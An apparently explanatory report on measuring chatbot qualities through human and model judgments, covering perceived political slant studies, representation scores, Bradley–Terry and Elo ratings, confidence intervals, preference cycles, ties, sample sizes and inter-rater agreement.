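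### What respondents saw in the models' answers

Harrison reports that for 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did. They saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times Google's. Those of xAI, Elon Musk's company, had the second largest, although the company advertises its lack of bias. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were so close to neutral that the differences could be due to chance.

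People saw a political slant on many more topics with some models than with others. According to Fox Business, OpenAI's o3 seemed to favour Democrats on 27 of the 30 topics and neither party on the other three. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to favour Democrats on six, Republicans on three and neither party on 21. Gemini's average slant was tiny mostly because people saw no slant on most topics, and partly because some of its leanings cancelled out.

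The researchers also told models to be neutral and had people judge the new answers. Respondents saw less slant in them and rated them higher in quality. The Polarization Research Lab reports that perceived left-leaning slant fell most among Republicans. In a neutral answer about the death penalty, a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and said the states remain divided.

The neutral answers also used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Some respondents may have reacted to this cautious tone instead of the content. Adding these words to a one-sided answer would test this. If people then rated it as less slanted, a developer could lower the score without making the arguments any fairer.

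*AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) describes a second round, which covered the major models available by late summer 2025. This time, people rated xAI's Grok as the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model they didn't see as noticeably left-leaning. Republicans again saw the most slant, but even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models for which Hall compares the parties. These models are now more than a year old, so neither round shows how slanted people would find current ones.

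Hall also found that Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a perceived slant, although people rated answers that favoured their own side higher than their opponents did. This is encouraging for developers who worry that users want flattery. However, people may call an answer unslanted because they like it, so the result doesn't show that removing slant would make them like an answer more.

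### Is the slant in the answers or in the readers?

The results by party are good evidence that the answers themselves contain something people recognise as left-leaning. A committed partisan can find a neutral answer hostile because it presents the other side's view. But if readers' politics alone explained the perceived slant, Democrats should have found the models right-leaning, and they mostly didn't.

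Human judgments are weaker evidence of how slanted a model is. If Republicans scored a model −0.20 and Democrats scored it −0.04, a panel with equal numbers of each would average −0.12, and one with three Democrats for every Republican would average −0.08. Neither average is the model's true slant, so evaluators should report each party's scores separately.

A more serious objection is that an accurate answer may favour one side. The LessWrong post argues that there is ample evidence against tariffs, and that most Republicans used to cite it. A model that reports this evidence could now appear left-wing because the Republican party has changed its position.

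Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reply that most of their questions depend on values, so facts can't settle them, and that Republicans, Democrats and independents all saw slant on many topics. They therefore don't believe respondents were mistaking facts for slant. The reply is convincing for the death penalty, where people can accept the same facts and still disagree, but less convincing for tariffs, which were also among the 30 topics. Agreement between the parties doesn't rule out this mistake, since Republicans and Democrats may both recognise a true statement as something Democrats tend to say.

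Hall accepts part of the objection, telling Harrison that the correct answer may differ from the one that seems neutral. In 2024, for example, someone asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it left the decision to the reader. Raters might find that answer free of partisan slant, but it would still be bad. The researchers planned to test questions on which the facts are clear. Other evaluators can have specialists check the answers for accuracy first, then show raters pairs that contain the same facts and differ only in emphasis.

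OpenAI told Fox Business that it designs ChatGPT to help people learn and explore ideas, "not to push particular viewpoints". It said that users can customise the chatbot and pointed to its written rules, under which ChatGPT should take an objective point of view on political questions. The researchers replied that they had measured how the models look to users by default, not what the companies intend. They also warned that customised chatbots could become echo chambers.

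Both sides could be right, because a company can sincerely aim for neutrality and still produce text that people see as slanted. The study doesn't show where the slant comes from, but a developer can use the results to see which topics need work.

### Asking whether people feel represented

Poole-Dayan and colleagues used half of the same political questions but instead asked raters, "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" Raters answered on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).

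Raters answering the slant question judge a property of the text, so in principle they could all agree. The representation question is about how well the text matches the rater's own views, so a supporter and an opponent of gun control should rate the same one-sided answer differently. Averaging their ratings would hide the difference the researchers wanted to measure.

They therefore grouped people by viewpoint before calculating a score. Each participant wrote a short statement of their own view on three questions and rated eight models' answers to each, in random order. They also voted on whether they agreed with at least ten statements by other participants. People who voted alike formed a group, and a model represented the group's viewpoint if its members gave the answer an average of at least 4. For one question, the model's coverage is

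$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of viewpoints represented}}{\text{number of viewpoints found}}$$

The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all questions. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as reasonable. A second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it.

The models' coverage averaged only 0.39 out of 1, or 0.48 with weighting. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. o4-mini's answer represented two of them, for a coverage of 0.33, or 0.66 with weighting because about two-thirds of participants held those views. The other seven models' answers represented none. An answer that sets out both sides may not satisfy anyone with a firm opinion, because half of it argues against their view.

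A one-sided answer can score well on this measure if most people are on that side. On carbon emissions, o4-mini represented only the pro-regulation view, which about 80% of participants held, so its weighted coverage was about 0.80. Raters looking for slant would probably have marked it down.

Across the political questions, o4-mini had the highest OvertonScore of the eight models. It was also the most slanted of the seven that appear in both studies. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between neutrality and representation in those seven, and suggest that there may be a trade-off. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlation is about 0.08 when o4-mini is excluded.

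Even two measures of slant can disagree, as they do for Meta's models. Meta said that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 did. But respondents in the slant study saw Llama 4 Maverick as slightly more slanted (−0.095 versus −0.080). Llama 4 also represented slightly fewer viewpoints on the political questions. These differences are small, but they give no sign that Meta's changes made its answers seem more neutral or helped more people find their own views in them.

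The wording should therefore depend on what the evaluator needs to know. A news site that wants its chatbot to seem impartial should ask readers about slant. A city council that uses a model to summarise residents' opinions on a new road should ask them whether the summary represents their views, because a summary can sound neutral and still leave out the people whose houses are in the road's path.

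## Turning choices into scores

When the raters have finished, the evaluator has a long list of choices and needs a score for each text or chatbot. Suppose the shop with the late parcels is testing three chatbots, A, B and C. Raters see two chatbots' replies to the same customer message and say which reply is more hostile. Each pair of chatbots gets 150 judgements:

| Pair | Choices of the first | Choices of the second |
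|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 50 |
| B and C | 100 | 50 |
| A and C | 120 | 30 |

The scores will measure hostility, so the shop should prefer the chatbot with the lowest one.

### Win rates

A chatbot's win rate is the share of its comparisons in which raters picked it, so a higher rate here means it seemed more hostile. A won 220 of its 300 comparisons (73%), B won 150 (50%) and C won 80 (27%). When every pair of chatbots is compared equally often, as here, win rates give the same order as the Bradley–Terry model described below.

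Win rates mislead when chatbots are compared with different opponents. Suppose the shop adds chatbot D, which is as hostile as B, but compares it only with C. Raters should pick D about 100 times in 150, as often as they picked B over C. D's win rate is then about 67% and B's is 50%, only because B was also compared with A.

The same problem appears in human comparisons of older open models reported in *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023). Flan-t5-xl won 36% of its comparisons against the strong Flan-t5-xxl. Dolly-v2-7b won 51% against Dolly-v2-12b, a weaker opponent that won only 21% of the time against Flan-t5-xxl. Although Dolly-v2-7b has the higher win rate, Flan-t5-xl should beat it about two times in three once the opponents are taken into account.

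### The Bradley–Terry model

That last figure comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item $i$ a strength $\gamma_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit the shop's data exactly. With these strengths, A should beat B in $4/(4+2)$ of their 150 comparisons, which is 100. B should beat C in $2/(2+1)$ of theirs, which is also 100 out of 150, and A should beat C in $4/(4+1)$, which is 120 out of 150. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. Chatbot D also gets a strength of 2, because it beat C as often as B did.

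In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the formula to a 1929 paper by Zermelo; Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. The formula differs from Thurstone's law mainly in the shape of the curve that turns distances into probabilities, and in practice the two give almost the same results. In the simplest version of Thurstone's law, the distance from A to C would be 1.19 units, and the distances from A to B and B to C would add up to 1.22.

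Real data rarely fit exactly, so a computer looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. At the best fit, the number of wins that the model expects for each item equals the number it actually had. Zermelo's method reaches this point by repeating one calculation:

$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)}$$

Here $W_i$ is the number of wins for item $i$, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. If all three strengths start at 1, the first round gives $220/(75+75) \approx 1.47$ for A, 1 for B and about 0.53 for C. Rescaled so that C is 1, the strengths are 2.75, 1.88 and 1. A second round gives 3.50, 2.04 and 1, a third gives 3.76, 2.03 and 1, and further rounds approach 4, 2 and 1.

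As with Thurstone's law, unanimous choices can leave no finite answer. If raters had picked A in all 300 of its comparisons, the calculation would never settle. Fang and colleagues give the general condition for a finite answer: however the evaluator divides the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten one in the other. The condition also fails if nobody has compared two of the chatbots, even indirectly. If a few items win or lose every comparison, the evaluator can add a small penalty for extreme strengths to keep the scores finite. The penalty then partly determines how far those items' scores are from the rest.

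Evaluators usually report strengths on the scale that chess uses for its Elo ratings:

$$R_i = 1500 + 400\log_{10}\gamma_i$$

This gives A a score of about 1741, B 1620 and C 1500, so neighbours are about 120 points apart. The 1500 is arbitrary. A gap of 120 points always means odds of about two to one, and a gap of 400 means ten to one.

### Elo ratings and the order of comparisons

The Elo system itself works differently. It starts every item at the same rating and updates two ratings after each comparison. The system first calculates how likely A was to win:

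$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

It then corrects A's rating by

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. B loses whatever A gains. The number $K$ sets the size of the steps.

Suppose A and B both start at 1500 and $K$ is 32. A wins the first comparison, which it had a 50% chance of winning, so it gains 16 points and leads 1516 to 1484. B wins the second, which it had only about a 45% chance of winning, so it gains 17.5 points and leads 1501.5 to 1498.5. Although each has won once, B is ahead because its win came later.

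With more comparisons, their order can have a large effect on the scores. If the system processed the 100 choices of A first and the 50 choices of B last, B would finish about 440 points above A. In the opposite order, A would finish about 600 points above B. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of 120 points in both cases, because it fits all the choices at once.

Whatever order the judgements are in, later comparisons count more towards the rating. That makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but not for a fixed set of replies. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models and shuffled the same results into different orders. When one model won 60% of the time, its rating was stable. When the models were nearly equal, a single order could rank the weaker one higher. They recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orders.

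With a smaller $K$, ratings fluctuate less but also adjust more slowly. In another of their simulations, model A beat B 51% of the time and B beat C 75% of the time. With $K = 1$, B was rated above A even when the ratings were averaged over 100 match orders, because B had gained so many points from C. With $K = 16$, A had the highest average rating.

Once a study is finished, the evaluator has all the raters' choices, so has little reason to use Elo for the final scores. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes how its public leaderboard, where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers, switched to Bradley–Terry for more stable ratings. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' choices, reports both kinds of score and notes that Bradley–Terry handles uneven match-ups better. Many leaderboards still call their scores "Elo" when they use only the Elo scale, so readers should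 check how the scores were calculated.

### How uncertain the scores are

Another 150 judgements of A and B would probably not split exactly 100 to 50. To see how much the gap might change, the evaluator can calculate the standard error of the logarithm of the odds:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{50}} \approx 0.173$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. One unit of log-odds is $400/\ln 10 \approx 174$ Elo points, so the margin here is about 59 points and the interval runs from 61 to 179. A is almost certainly more hostile than B, but the odds of a rater picking A as the more hostile could be anywhere from about 1.4 to one to 2.8 to one.

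This calculation uses only the comparisons between A and B. The comparisons with C also give indirect evidence about the gap, so fitting all 450 judgements together narrows the interval to about 50 points either way.

Both figures assume that the judgements are independent, which they aren't if the same people keep making them. A rater who finds sarcasm more hostile than swearing will apply that view every time. If raters give $m$ judgements each, a common approximation is that the variance grows by a factor of

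$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgements by the same rater. Suppose 15 people made ten judgements each of A and B, with a correlation of 0.2. The factor is 2.8, and the interval grows by its square root, from 59 to about 99 points either way.

Repeated prompts can be worse. Suppose the 150 judgements of A and B cover only five customer messages, with 30 judgements of each. Raters choose A's reply as the more hostile all 30 times for each of two messages about refunds, and 16, 12 and 12 times for the other three. The total is still 100, but A's whole lead comes from its two replies about refunds. For the other three messages, raters choose B's reply more often, by 50 to 40. A shop that gets few questions about refunds might find A no more hostile than B.

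Resampling can show how much the result depends on particular raters or prompts:

1. The computer draws as many raters as took part, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. It keeps all the judgements of each rater it drew, counting them twice for a rater it drew twice, and fits the strengths again.
3. It repeats this at least 1,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.
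4. It does the same with prompts in place of raters.

In the example with five messages, resampling single judgements would put A's share of the choices between about 59% and 74%. Resampling whole messages puts it between 43% and 91%, so the data no longer show that A is more hostile. To account for both raters and messages, the computer can resample both each time. It then weights each judgement by the number of times it drew the rater multiplied by the number of times it drew the message. No resampling method works well with only five messages, and the remedy is to write more of them.

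*SciArena* (2025), which ranks models by their answers about scientific literature, used 100 repetitions. A 95% interval then leaves only two or three results beyond each end, so the ends are rather uncertain.

Intervals can also show how firm a ranking is. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) gives each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. In LMArena's *Arena-Rank* example with ten models from 2025, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro placed second with a score of 1098 and an interval from 1082 to 1114, but it could have ranked anywhere from second to sixth. An interval for the gap between two models is better for choosing between them, because their separate intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference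 is clear.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing a few choices from a large collection can change which model comes first. Evaluators should therefore treat a narrow lead for first place as a tie.

Collecting more votes narrows the intervals but doesn't remove a bias that the voters share. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began counting votes from a new source in May 2026, partly to narrow its intervals. These voters favoured the answer on the left, which Arena had to correct for separately.

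### When the majority goes round in a circle

Suppose the shop's results for A and B and for B and C stay the same, but raters now choose C over A 100 times out of 150. The majority then finds A more hostile than B, B more hostile than C, and C more hostile than A.

Majority choices can form a cycle even if every rater is consistent. Imagine three groups of 50 raters, who order three chatbots from most to least hostile as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. When asked which of two chatbots is more hostile, the first and third groups choose A over B, the first and second choose B over C, and the second and third choose C over A, each time by a majority of two to one. Perhaps A swears, B is sarcastic and C ignores the customer's question, and the groups disagree about which of these is worst.

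Each chatbot has now won 150 of its 300 comparisons, so all three have a win rate of 50%. The Bradley–Terry model also gives them equal strengths, just as it would if raters couldn't tell them apart. No single scale can represent these preferences, because it would have to place A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Social choice theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if people's rankings are random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Raters' views of hostility are far from random, so cycles should be much rarer there. They are more likely for a broad quality such as "better", which people understand differently. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly argues that cycles in language models' choices, which evaluators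 usually treat as noise, can come from mixing several consistent rankings.

The evaluator can look for cycles by checking every set of three items. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) did this with language models' results on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Instead of using raters' votes, it counted three measures at a time, such as accuracy, running time and output length, as votes on which model was better. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. It also recorded the smallest margin in each cycle, because a cycle with a tiny margin could disappear if the results changed slightly.

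With human raters, the margin is how far the weakest of the three majorities is above 50%. Some cycles will appear by chance. If three chatbots are equally hostile, the three majorities point in random directions and form a cycle one time in four. The evaluator therefore needs to test whether the choices differ from the model's predictions by more than chance would explain:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

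In the cycle above, the model predicts that raters will choose each chatbot 75 times in every pair, but they chose one 100 times and the other 50. Each pair contributes $25^2/75 + 25^2/75 \approx 16.7$, for a total of 50. With three items, chance alone would produce a total above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the model clearly doesn't fit. In the original example the total is 0. The threshold rises with the number of items, because $n$ items form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs but the model has only $n-1$ free strengths to fit them.

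This test also assumes independent judgements, so a safer check is to resample the raters and see how often the cycle reappears. When there are many items, counting cycles is better than examining each one. The 24 models in the slant study, for example, form 2,024 sets of three. The evaluator can simulate choices from the fitted strengths, with the same number of judgements per pair, and count the cycles in the simulated data. If the real data contain many more cycles than the simulated data, one scale is not enough to describe the choices, and the evaluator should publish the results for each pair alongside the scores.

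### Scoring ties

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not allow for answers of "equal" or "neither". Suppose the 150 judgements of A and B were 80 choices of A, 30 of B and 40 ties. Evaluators usually count each tie as half a win for each side, which gives A 100 wins and B 50, and the gap is again 120 points. If they discard the ties, A has 80 wins to B's 30, and the gap is 170 points. Both figures are valid, but the smaller gap describes all the judgements and the larger one only those in which raters saw a difference.

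*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) counts each tie as 0.5. SciArena gets the same scores by duplicating every vote and splitting the tied votes evenly between the two sides. This doubles the apparent number of judgements, so an interval calculated from the duplicated votes would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.4. Resampling the original votes avoids this problem.

A third approach is to predict ties as well as wins. In Davidson's version of the model, one of those that Fang and colleagues list,

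$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j + \nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}$$

where $\nu$ describes how readily raters call a tie. Ties are most likely between items of equal strength, so the model treats many ties as a sign that two items are close. This works for "equal" but less well for "neither", which may mean only that both replies are harmless.

When a judge declares many ties, counting each one as half a win pushes all the scores together. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, used four language models as judges of text quality. One judge, MiniMax-M3, declared a tie in 93% of its comparisons. Its ratings of machine-made texts all fell between 1469 and 1532, and it ranked random lists of common words third. Another judge, Nemotron, declared a tie in 22% and ranked the same lists near the bottom. A narrow range of scores may therefore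 reflect frequent ties, so evaluators should report the share of ties with the scores.

### How many comparisons to collect

The number of comparisons needed between two chatbots depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. The table shows how many direct, independent comparisons give an 80% chance that the 95% interval will exclude a tie.

| True gap in Elo points | Share of wins | Comparisons needed |
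|---|---|---|
| 120 | 67% | About 75 |
| 50 | 57% | About 390 |
| 20 | 53% | About 2,400 |
| 10 | 51% | About 9,500 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. If the same raters and prompts recur, the evaluator needs more.

Published studies sometimes have far fewer comparisons. Franca and Tong asked nine people to compare 35-word passages from twelve language models and from real web pages. After removing four flagged entries, they had 300 comparisons, or 41 to 49 for each source. Each rating is therefore uncertain by about 100 Elo points either way, even if every judgement was independent and the opponents' ratings were exact. The model ELF-M scored 1628 and the human text 1555, but this 73-point gap is too small to show that people preferred the machine's writing. The 279-point gap between ELF-M and the lowest-rated model is much more convincing. Franca and Tong advise readers to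 look only at broad tiers. They updated the Elo ratings sequentially, so some of the differences may come from the order of the comparisons.

Scoring many separate texts is a different problem because the number of possible pairs grows quickly. A hundred replies form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Evaluators don't need to compare them all. Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that the number of random comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $N \log N$, where $N$ is the number of texts. Going from 100 texts to 1,000 therefore takes about 15 times as many comparisons, even though there are about 100 times as many possible pairs.

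They found this pattern in simulations and then checked it with human raters. Workers compared pairs of Twitter conversations about climate change, drawn from a set of 41, and chose the one in each pair that showed more disagreement. Two workers judged each of the 820 pairs, giving 1,640 judgements. The researchers then calculated scores from random subsets of these judgements and checked how well the scores sorted conversations into a more and a less controversial half.

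The result is useful for planning. If a pilot with 100 replies needs 600 comparisons to give stable results, the full study of 1,000 replies will need about 9,000. These would cost $1,800 at the 20 cents per comparison that Narimanzadeh and colleagues paid. But they have not proved the rule, and they tested it on only 41 conversations. They also had no independent measure of the true scores, so they compared the scores from each subset with those from the full set, which included that subset. This makes the larger subsets look more accurate than they are. Finally, sorting texts into two halves takes fewer comparisons than putting them in a precise order.

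Asking raters to rank longer lists could reduce the cost further. In *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, Haak and Schaer (2025) simulated both 1,000 texts with known degrees of bias and judges who made more mistakes when two texts were similarly biased. They measured success by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the calculated order matches the true one.

| Method | Cost, in pairwise comparisons | Rank correlation |
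|---|---|---|
| 24 rounds of pairs | 12,000 | 0.92 |
| 24 rounds, dropping the most extreme texts along the way | 4,759 | 0.89 |
| Three rounds of ranked lists of ten | 1,500 | 0.93 |

Ranking lists of ten texts cost an eighth as much as comparing pairs and gave slightly better results. Each round divided the texts into 100 lists, and each list implied the order of 45 pairs, so three rounds gave 13,500 pairs. Bradley–Terry scores were more accurate than Elo scores in every simulation, and matching texts with similar scores worked better than pairing them at random. An evaluator can therefore use Elo during the study to choose which texts to compare next, and Bradley–Terry afterwards to calculate the scores.

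After their simulations, Haak and Schaer tested real news sentences with language models as the judges and no human raters. With GPT-5-nano, lists and pairs agreed about equally well with experts' labels of which sentences were biased, with average F1 scores of 0.784 and 0.790. It is much less certain that lists would save people effort, because Haak and Schaer counted a list of ten as the same amount of work as five pairs, since both contain ten texts. A person who ranks ten replies will probably reread several, so the list could easily take longer than five comparisons.

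The 45 pairs from one list are also not 45 independent judgements. If a rater misreads one reply, up to nine pairs may be wrong. When calculating intervals, the evaluator should therefore resample whole lists or whole raters. It is also possible to fit the lists directly with the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry that treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the most hostile item from the whole list, then the most hostile of those left, and so on. For the shop's three chatbots, the chance of the order A-B-C is

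$$\frac{4}{4+2+1} \times \frac{2}{2+1} \approx 0.38$$

A small pilot can show whether lists save time with real people. The shop could give some raters pairs and others lists of five or ten, record how long each group takes, and compare the split-half reliability of the scores each group produces in the same number of paid hours.

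## Reading disagreement among raters

Suppose 100 raters compare a reply from chatbot A with one from chatbot B, and 60 of them say A's reply is more hostile. That split could have four different causes:

- Carelessness: only 20 people read the replies, and all of them choose A. The other 80 click at random, so half of them choose A too.
- An unclear question: 60 people take "hostile" to mean rude and choose A, which is curt. The other 40 take it to mean unhelpful and choose B, which refuses a refund.
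- Nearly equal texts: everyone finds the choice hard, and each person would choose A about six times in ten.
- Different standards or experience: everyone understands the question in the same way, but A swears and B is condescending. Swearing bothers 60 people more, and condescension bothers the other 40 more.

To tell these apart, the evaluator can show people the same pair again later, add a pair with an obvious answer, and try a clearer question on new raters. In this example, the results would be roughly as follows:

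| Cause | Raters who change their answer on the repeat | Obvious pair | Clearer question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | 40% | Still splits 60 to 40 | No effect |
| Unclear question | Few | Nearly unanimous | Split mostly disappears |
| Nearly equal texts | 48% | Nearly unanimous | No effect |
| Different standards | Few | Nearly unanimous | Split remains |

Real data usually mix these causes. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on rater disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) note that an ambiguous text can divide readers by background. They also cite a study in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If raters choosing between two texts contradict themselves that often, two raters with identical views will also disagree about 25% of the time. A 30% disagreement rate between different people is therefore little evidence of lasting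 differences between them.

### Carelessness and unclear questions

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They later removed 19 raters for poor work. Some had been suspiciously fast, and others had given every conversation the same label. To identify the fast raters, the researchers counted how often each person took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time, which was two minutes per conversation. At the median pace, the whole task took nearly 12 hours, so even a conscientious rater could have become careless.

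The design of the questions probably added to the disagreement. Raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made the whole conversation unsafe. If a rater wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of the questions, independently each time, the share of perfectly safe conversations that the rater marks as unsafe is

$$1 - 0.98^{16} \approx 0.28$$

Raters can also agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reason. In their toxicity survey, Kumar and colleagues asked anyone who called a comment toxic to say whether it was an insult, a threat, profanity or another kind of toxicity. When all five raters called a comment toxic, they chose identical categories only 0.4% of the time. Exact matches were bound to be rare because raters could pick several categories, but the category labels are still much less reliable than the overall verdicts.

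More detailed instructions can increase agreement and still make an evaluation worse. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) describe a study of television violence in which coders agreed closely but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would do. The coders applied the rules consistently, but the rules did not match what people mean by violence. For subjective qualities, Kraus and Kroll recommend relying more on raters' own understanding of the terms.

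### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of texts to which two raters give the same label. It can be high just because one label is very common. Suppose two raters agree on 90 of 100 chatbot replies, and each labels 90 of them harmless. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have said "harmless" 81% of the time and "hostile" 1% of the time, so they would have agreed on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

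$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The lower figure is fair, because the raters agree much less about hostile replies than about harmless ones. They agreed on only five of the 15 replies that at least one of them labelled hostile. If each had labelled half the replies hostile and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80.

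Kraus and Kroll found a more extreme case when they compared two automatic filters for a workplace chatbot on 7,795 questions. The filters agreed on 87% of them, but kappa was only 0.09. One filter flagged 87 questions and the other flagged 1,052, with only 64 in common.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who label the same texts. Krippendorff's alpha also works when there are many raters and each sees only some of the texts:

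$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same text, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole collection. In the example with 100 replies, $D_o$ is 0.10. The two raters gave 180 "harmless" labels and 20 "hostile" ones, so

$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 180 \times 20}{200 \times 199} \approx 0.181$$

and alpha is about 0.45, almost the same as kappa. On a numerical scale, evaluators can square the differences between ratings, so that a 1 and a 2 count as a disagreement of 1 and a 1 and a 5 count as 16. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 at chance level.

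### Why close pairs should have low agreement

Thurstone's method and the Bradley–Terry model both need some disagreement to measure the distance between texts. If a share $p$ of raters choose one text, two raters drawn at random will agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If two-thirds of raters find chatbot A's reply more hostile than chatbot B's in every pair, two raters will agree 56% of the time. With the replies randomly placed on the left or right, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so kappa is only 0.11. Even so, 150 such judgements can be enough to show that A is more hostile. Telling the raters to agree more, or dropping the pairs on which they split, would remove the evidence of how close the two chatbots are.

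Low agreement on obvious pairs is a much better warning sign. In a pilot by Kumar and colleagues, agreement was 90% for comments with the lowest Perspective scores but only 65% to 68% for those scoring between 0.5 and 0.8. They drew half of their final collection from that middle range to study disagreement.

A single alpha therefore means little without a description of the texts and the task. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, calculated alpha for several collections, including the two described above:

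| What people judged | Texts | Average ratings per text | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments (Kumar and colleagues) | 107,620 | 4.7 | 0.27 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (Aroyo and colleagues) | 350 | 123 | 0.24 |
| Offensiveness | 1,500 | 8.7 | 0.29 |
| Politeness | 3,718 | 6.7 | 0.44 |

The alpha for the chatbot conversations covers all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed, so careless work may have lowered it a little.

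Alpha describes how well individual raters agree, but evaluators usually care about the average of many ratings. If alpha is close to the typical correlation between two raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings:

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

For the toxicity data, with five raters and an alpha of 0.27, the reliability of the average rating is 0.65. For the safety data, with 123 raters and an alpha of 0.24, it is 0.97. The safety averages are therefore much more stable, even though the individual raters agree slightly less. But an average can be stable even when two groups of raters hold opposite views.

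### When groups of raters differ

Kumar and colleagues estimated how much each trait affected ratings, holding the other traits constant. The odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others, and 1.13 times as high for members of racial or ethnic minorities. Religion made a larger difference, with odds 1.84 times as high for people who considered it very important as for those who considered it unimportant. A designer who balanced the panel only by race and sexuality would not have accounted for this difference.

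Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, found much smaller differences. They had an African American pool, an LGBTQ pool and a control pool of raters judge 25,500 news comments, with five ratings per comment from each pool. The LGBTQ pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were less than 5% higher than the control pool's. If the control pool called 10% of comments toxic, the LGBTQ pool would call about 10.4% toxic, compared with about 15.4% for LGBTQ+ raters under the odds ratio from Kumar's survey. The African American pool didn't differ clearly from the control pool on toxicity, and was slightly less likely to call comments insults.

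Recruitment may explain part of the gap between the two studies. The company that hired raters for Goyal and colleagues asked candidates 50 screening questions about toxicity and chose the highest scorers among those who got at least 75% right. This favoured people who already shared the researchers' idea of toxicity. Kumar and colleagues had no such test and used more contested comments.

The overall odds also hide disagreements in both directions. For about 12% of the comments, the average toxicity rating from the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned African American or LGBTQ identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly. With only five raters in each pool, some one-point gaps would occur by chance, but chance wouldn't make them more common in comments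 about identity.

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, found that whether members of a targeted group rate content as more toxic than outsiders do depends on the group. They collected six ratings for each of 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups, three from members of the group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. Alpha ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women.

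Some of those conflicting verdicts must be due to the small panels. If readers of every background split evenly over a post, two panels of three will reach opposite majority verdicts half the time. Small panels can't explain why outsiders were stricter about some groups and more lenient about others. A better explanation may be that Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about, so outsiders had to guess how other people would react.

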